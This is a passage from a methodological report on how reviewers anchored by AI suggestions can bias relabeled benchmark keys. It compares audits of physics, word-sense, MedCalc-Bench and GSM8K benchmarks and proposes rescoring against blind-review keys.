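This calculation uses the full acceptance rate instead of the anchoring measure, because a wrong key inflates the score whether or not the suggestion caused the error. At u = 30%, reviewers accepted about 36 wrong suggestions, and the corrected score is 88.1%. But if the 30% came from reviewers accepting 9 of 30 planted errors, u could plausibly be from 17% to 48%, and the corrected score from about 84% to 90%. The range would be wider if the planted errors were easier to spot than the model's other mistakes.

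The organizers can narrow the range by having specialists relabel a random sample of the accepted items blind. Suppose the specialists relabel 40 of the 83, which takes under seven hours, and find that 17 of the accepted labels are wrong. The 95% interval for the share of wrong labels is about 29% to 58%, or 24 to 48 of the 83, which puts the corrected score between about 87% and 89%. When time is limited, this is a better use of specialists than planting more errors because it checks the labels that will enter the benchmark. It also identifies which labels are wrong, so the organizers can see which rival models lost points on them. Planted errors give only a total, so a correction based on them can't show whether a rival should have ranked higher.

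## Judging a published relabeling

Most published relabelings report how many keys changed and how far the scores rose. A rise can come from better keys, from the choice of items, or from reviewers who followed a model's suggestion. To tell these apart, readers need to know how the team ran the review. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Who or what flagged the items? If one model's failures decided what people reviewed, the review could raise that model's score but hardly lower it.
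2. What did reviewers see before they answered? The key, a model's answer, its reasons, highlighted options and machine-written summaries can all anchor them.
3. Did anyone review items blind? Even a small blind sample gives an estimate of how many new keys are wrong.
4. Did people check unflagged items? If not, nobody knows how many wrong keys remain or which models they favor.
5. Did the team score the model that flagged the items or suggested the answers? If so, readers should compare its rise with that of models that took no part.
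6. Are the reviewers' first answers public? Final keys hide disagreements, changes of mind and close votes.

A bad answer to one of these questions shows a risk of anchoring, but the new keys may still be right, because reviewers who saw a suggestion may have accepted it for good reasons.

### Four recent repairs

Two of the repairs below appeared earlier in this report: the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, and Philippov and colleagues' correction of a word-sense benchmark with three lexicographers.

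The third concerns MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a model can calculate standard medical scores from a patient's notes. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind each label. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro over the 1,047 test cases twice. In the first pass, the model was given each label and its derivation, and it flagged 279 labels as likely errors. In a separate pass, it was given only the note and the question, and it calculated a new score. Physicians reviewed 50 of the cases where the new and original labels differed.

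In the fourth, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks. They chose the questions that most broke an expected pattern, which is that models that do well on the rest of a benchmark should usually do well on any one question. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of a benchmark's flagged questions. In a separate trial, OpenAI's o1 first judged 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and people then reviewed its verdicts.

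| Question | Ansari and colleagues (four benchmarks) | Philippov and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who flagged the items? | GPT-5.6-Sol, by failing them | Eight variants of GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Statistics on the answers of 40 to 91 models |
| What did reviewers see first? | Question, key, model's response and an AI-written review | Sentence and all its candidate senses, some highlighted | Patient note and question | Flagged questions; in the GSM8K trial, o1's verdict and reasons |
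| Did anyone review blind? | No | Partly: sources hidden, highlights visible | Yes, 50 cases | No mention of it |
| Did people check unflagged items? | No | No | No | Only in the GSM8K trial |
| Did the team score the flagging model? | Yes | Yes | No, only later models | No rescoring |
| Are first answers public? | Data and code are; the paper counts disagreements | Yes, with reasons | Yes | Data and code are |

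The physics column leaves out two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, for which Ansari and colleagues used a better procedure. Experts checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, regardless of the model's answers. The protocol asked them to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. CritPt's solutions are private, so the experts had to derive their own. This is much closer to blind review, although each question had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools.

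None of these projects had people check a random sample of unflagged items. As a substitute, Philippov and colleagues measured how often five model families outside their panel rejected the 4,554 labels that no lexicographer had reviewed. All five rejected 16 of the labels, and at least four rejected 51, or 1.1%. This suggests that few of the labels are obviously wrong, but the check can't reveal wrong labels that the models also accept.

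### What the reviewers had in front of them

For the four physics benchmarks in the table, PhD students attributed each failure to the benchmark, the grader or the model. They had to judge the question and its reference solution first, but this rule gives limited protection against anchoring because it only sets the order of their decisions. The model's response and an AI-written preliminary review were available to them from the start. Ansari and colleagues don't name the model that wrote these reviews. If it was GPT-5.6-Sol, the model was in effect reviewing its own failures.

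Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and gave matching labels on 140 of them, or 71%. A third review settled the other 56. Both students had the same AI review, so some of their agreement may come from it.

Most of those 56 disputes hardly affected the scores. If one student blamed the benchmark and the other the grader, the model gained either way, because the team would drop the question or credit the answer. But in 22 disputes, one student blamed the model and the other did not. The final tally for these four benchmarks contains only 12 model errors, so at least 10 of the 22 disputes ended in the model's favor. Those decisions may have been right, but the third reviewer had a lot of influence, and Ansari and colleagues don't say whether that person knew the earlier labels.

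The rules also made it easier to excuse the model than to blame it. A reviewer could blame the model only if the question was well posed and the reference solution was correct. An AI review could therefore lead a student to excuse the model by raising a plausible doubt about the wording, even without showing that the model was right. Clever readers can find ambiguity in many sound questions.

The lexicographers had a milder cue. They could choose any sense from the full dictionary list or answer that none fitted. Philippov and colleagues highlighted the senses that were plausible according to the earlier annotation or the flagging systems, to make long lists easier to navigate. They hid the source of each highlight, told the lexicographers that a highlight was not a hint, and asked them to analyze the sentence before noting whether their choice was highlighted. They acknowledge that the highlights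 could still anchor people.

The published counts allow a rough check for anchoring. The lexicographers settled on a sense for 307 of the 363 flagged items, keeping 96 old labels and changing 211. GPT-5.5's best run matches 190 of the 211 new labels. So the lexicographers chose something other than the old label or GPT-5.5's answer on only 21 of the 307 items, or 7%.

Strong anchoring on the highlighted senses would produce this result. The same result would occur if one of the two leading candidates was nearly always right, and the requirement that two of the three experts agree removed 29 items on which their choices were scattered. Having other lexicographers label a sample of the same items without highlights would show which explanation is right.

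Two other results are better evidence that the experts didn't simply follow the flagging model. They rejected GPT-5.5's answer on about a third of the 307 items. They also agreed with it no more than with two models that had no part in the flagging (Cohen's kappa was 0.544 for GPT-5.5, 0.544 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.557 for Claude Fable 5). This comparison wouldn't detect a pull towards answers that all three models gave, and the models agreed with one another far more (0.788) than with the experts.

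In the MedCalc-Bench audit, the physicians received only the patient's note and the question. Ye and colleagues withheld the original label and Gemini's to reduce anchoring. The physicians recomputed the score "from first principles in most of these", but Ye and colleagues don't explain what happened in the rest. The three physicians also co-authored the study, and only one of them worked on each case, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed.

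An earlier check in the same project shows why the difference matters. One physician picked seven flagged cases in his own specialty, read each original label and the model's critique of it, and agreed with the critique every time. Even if he had picked the cases at random, seven agreements would be consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 65%. He had also read the critique before forming a view. In the blind review, the physicians' answers matched the model's new labels in 37 of the 50 cases, or 74%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because agreeing that a label is wrong is easier than arriving at the same replacement. Still, a reader who saw only the first result would have expected far fewer than 13 disagreements in the blind review.

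Reviewers saw the most explicit suggestions in the GSM8K trial by Truong and colleagues. For each question, o1 received the answer key and several models' responses, judged whether the question was valid, and named the type of flaw with a short justification. Experts then reviewed these judgments so that they wouldn't have to read many model responses themselves. Reading those responses is the only way to discover that a grader has rejected correct answers. In one question about popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

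A model's verdict does little harm for this kind of flaw, because anyone can see that $7 and $7.00 are equal. Truong and colleagues report that o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision, but of the 30 or so invalid questions, 28 had grading problems, one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether experts would catch o1's mistakes about keys. The 98% is also puzzling, since one false alarm and 30 correct flags would already give a precision of 97%. It may instead mean that 98 of 100 verdicts were correct.

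### How much of the rise anchoring could explain

On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's original score of 47.3% is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If it had scored zero on the 86 questions that auditors dropped, removing them would have raised its score to 82% (95.5 / 116), more than the 78.7% it reached after the audit. The choice of which questions to drop could therefore account for the entire rise, even without changes to any answer key or grade.

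Dropping a broken question is reasonable, since a question with a wrong answer key can't measure physics ability. But the new score depends on whether the 86 questions really were broken. If anchored reviewers dropped ten sound questions that the model had failed, restoring them would lower its score from 78.7% to about 72%, and restoring 20 such questions would lower it to about 67%. Moderate anchoring could therefore explain a noticeable part of the rise, but only very strong anchoring could explain most of it.

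Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often answered correctly where the reference was wrong, so the dropped questions weren't simply the ones it couldn't do. They also scored five other models. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score rose on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.6-Sol's failures determined which questions people checked, and on CMT-Benchmark, where experts checked everything.

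| Model | Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | CMT-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.4 | 26.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.9 | 27.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.5 | 27.1 |

All the models gained a lot on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that many of the original questions were faulty. But GPT-5.6-Sol gained the most on the benchmark where the questions were selected based on its own failures, and only the fourth most on the other. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.2 to 3.0 points on the first benchmark and shrank from 7.5 to 2.0 on the second. Biased selection would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because three points on 116 questions is only three or four questions, and the benchmarks differ in other ways.

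Anchoring can explain much less on PHYBench, a set that extends to Physics Olympiad problems. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, and reviewers blamed the grader for 40 of its 56 failures. In one of them, the model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6) and got no credit, although this equals the answer key's √6P/18. A reviewer can settle such a case with a line of algebra, whatever an AI review has said.

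CritPt is the hardest of the physics cases to interpret. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt's 70 challenges. On the 56 that experts checked, the model scored 82.6% against the experts' own solutions before they repaired any questions, and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after the repairs. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in evaluation, which is plausible given the grading errors they found elsewhere. But the answer keys also changed, and the experts who wrote the new ones could use AI tools. If some of them started from a model's derivation, the new keys could share its mistakes. Comparing the experts' solutions with the private official ones would settle this.

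The word-sense scores moved much less. Philippov and colleagues scored the same stored answers against the old and new labels for 4,861 words:

| System | Old labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 95.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.9% | 95.2% | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 94.9% | +2.8 |
| ConSeC (an older, specialized system) | 84.2% | 84.9% | +0.7 |

GPT-5.5 rose from third to first among the leading models. The differences are too small to establish a real order, as Philippov and colleagues say, but a rise is what one would expect, because experts saw an item only if at least six of the eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the old label. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this selection gives language models a "structural tailwind".

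The same rule affects another of their results. After the relabeling, GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 items and lost it on only five. They offer this as evidence that the gains are real fixes to specific answers. The 190 gains may well be real fixes, but the fact that there were only five losses is very little evidence of it, because people hardly ever reviewed an item on which GPT-5.5 agreed with the old label. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were flagged, lost credit on 17.

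Claude Fable 5 is the best check in the study because it couldn't have influenced which items people saw. Its gain of 3.3 points suggests that most of GPT-5.5's 3.8-point gain doesn't depend on GPT-5.5 having flagged the items. The extra half point, about 25 items, could come from the choice of items, from the highlights or from GPT-5.5 being right more often. Mistakes that both models make would raise both scores if they ended up in the new labels, so the comparison can't rule them out.

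In the MedCalc-Bench audit, Ye and colleagues found that four later models scored 16 to 23 points higher on the new labels than on the originals. Anchoring among the physicians can't explain this, because they worked blind and supplied only 50 of the 887 labels. The audit's model supplied the other 837, and nobody reviewed those individually for errors.

The blind sample gives a rough estimate of how many labels are still wrong. Gemini's new labels disagreed with the originals in 286 cases, and physicians replaced the labels in 50 of them. If 26% of the other 236 are wrong, as in the physicians' sample, about 61 wrong labels remain, or 7% of the 887. A model that matched all of them would score seven points higher than it should. Because the sample has only 50 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 points. The remaining labels may be better than this estimate suggests,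 because the physicians' cases were among those with the largest disagreements, and Ye and colleagues corrected some unreviewed labels when the physicians' answers revealed a systematic mistake.

Another part of the rise comes from a change in the rules. Every original label was an answer, but 66 of the new ones indicate that the note doesn't contain enough information. A model that correctly declined to answer in those cases would gain up to 7.4 points.

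The new labels are still much better than the old ones. The physicians agreed with 74% of the new labels in their sample, compared with only 20% of the original ones. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, one on the old labels and one on the new. The copy trained on the new labels matched the physicians 51.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the other. A reader can reasonably conclude that the old labels understated what models could do, but not that the new scores are exact.

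Truong and colleagues didn't publish corrected scores, so there is no rise in scores to explain. They cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. A summary by the Stanford AI Lab puts GSM8K's error rate at up to 5%, "a total of 88 questions", but 88 is almost 9% of the 997 questions Truong's team analyzed. It helps to check the counts behind any percentage in a published dataset repair.

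### Corrections that readers can check for themselves

Readers can assess the risk of anchoring by working through some of the corrections. In one question from Humanity's Last Exam, two observers in different frames of reference look at four stars, and the task is to find a ratio of the form (1 − cos A) / (1 − cos B). The answer key gave −√2. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so the key is wrong regardless of what the reviewer saw. Confirming the model's answer of 2 − √2 takes a derivation, but the reviewer found that the reference solution had the right expression and contained an error only in the final arithmetic.

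A UGPhysics question is much less clear. It asks whether, for some starting conditions, a particle on a spring can return to its equilibrium position faster when the resistance is below a critical value. The model answered yes, but the answer key was no. The reviewer sided with the model because a particle can reach that position sooner by overshooting it, and suggested that the question's author may have meant returning without overshoot. Another physicist could have assumed the second meaning and marked the model wrong. An AI review with an argument for either reading could easily have changed the decision.

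The word-sense corrections vary just as widely. The old label for "week" in "for the past week" referred to seven days starting on Sunday, which is plainly too narrow. The lexicographers also changed "however" from a sense that expresses concession to one that expresses contrast. All three lexicographers agreed, but the distinction is so fine that a highlight could have influenced their choice.

Twenty randomly chosen corrections would give a reader a fair idea of the mix. If nearly all of them are like the star question, it matters little that reviewers saw a suggestion. If many are like the spring question, the reader should want blind answers before trusting a difference of a few points. The examples printed in a paper are a poor substitute because authors tend to choose the clearest ones.

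### Rescoring with three sets of keys

A team can resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing three scores for every model: one on the original keys, one on the new keys and one on keys from a blind review. Take the earlier 1,000-item example, with two equally accurate models that err independently and reviewers who accept 30% of the wrong suggestions. Suppose that blind reviewers reach the same wrong answers 10% of the time and otherwise find the right ones:

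| Keys | Suggesting model | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 82.7% | 0.7 points |
| New, with suggestions visible | 91.7% | 84.7% | 7.0 points |
| New, from blind review | 89.4% | 86.8% | 2.6 points |

Showing the suggestions accounts for 4.4 of the seven points, which is the difference between the last two rows. Most of the remaining 2.6 points come from mistakes that reviewers make without any help, all on items that the suggesting model had missed. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the suggesting model was far better than its rival.

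The comparison works only if the answer keys are the only thing that changes between rows. The team should store each model's answers once and score those same answers against every set of keys, as Philippov and colleagues did. Ansari and colleagues ran the models again on the remaining physics questions, and on some benchmarks they also replaced the grader, so the score increases they report combine the effects of several changes.

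When a review drops questions, the team should also report a score on the remaining questions using the original keys and grader. The difference between this score and the original one is the effect of dropping questions, and any further rise comes from new keys or better grading.

A blind review of every item may cost too much, but a random sample of the reviewed items gives an estimate:

Blind-key score ≈ new-key score + (reviewed items / all items) × average change in credit

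For each sampled item, the change is +1 if the model gains credit under the blind key, −1 if it loses credit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose new lexicographers label 60 of the 307 word-sense items without highlights, and GPT-5.5 loses credit on nine and gains it on three. The average change is −0.1. Since the 307 items are 6.3% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5's score falls by about 0.6 points, more than its 0.4-point lead over Claude Fable 5. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of 0.1, so the team would need a larger sample to determine which model ranks higher. It would also have to do the same calculation for Claude Fable 5, which might lose credit on the same items.

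The table should include several models that were not used in the review, with at least one from a different company and one newer than the review, as Claude Fable 5 was for the word senses. Because leading models share so many mistakes, the team should also include systems of a different kind. The older word-sense systems gained less than a point from the relabeling, and one of them, SANDWiCH, lost 0.9. They may simply be worse at the hard words, but a reader who saw only the leading language models would not know that the gains differed.

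The team should release one record for each item, with the old key, every suggestion or highlight that reviewers saw, each reviewer's first answer and reason, and the final key. Anyone can then rescore the models under a different rule, such as counting only changes that all reviewers agreed on. The release also needs a fixed version number. Unless published scores include it, readers can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a different set of answers. MedCalc-Bench's makers began posting revised versions in November 2025, including one called "Verified", but Ye and colleagues found no account of how the makers had verified it. Ye and colleagues also found signs that Anthropic's scores for its healthcare launch in January 2026 came from the original version.
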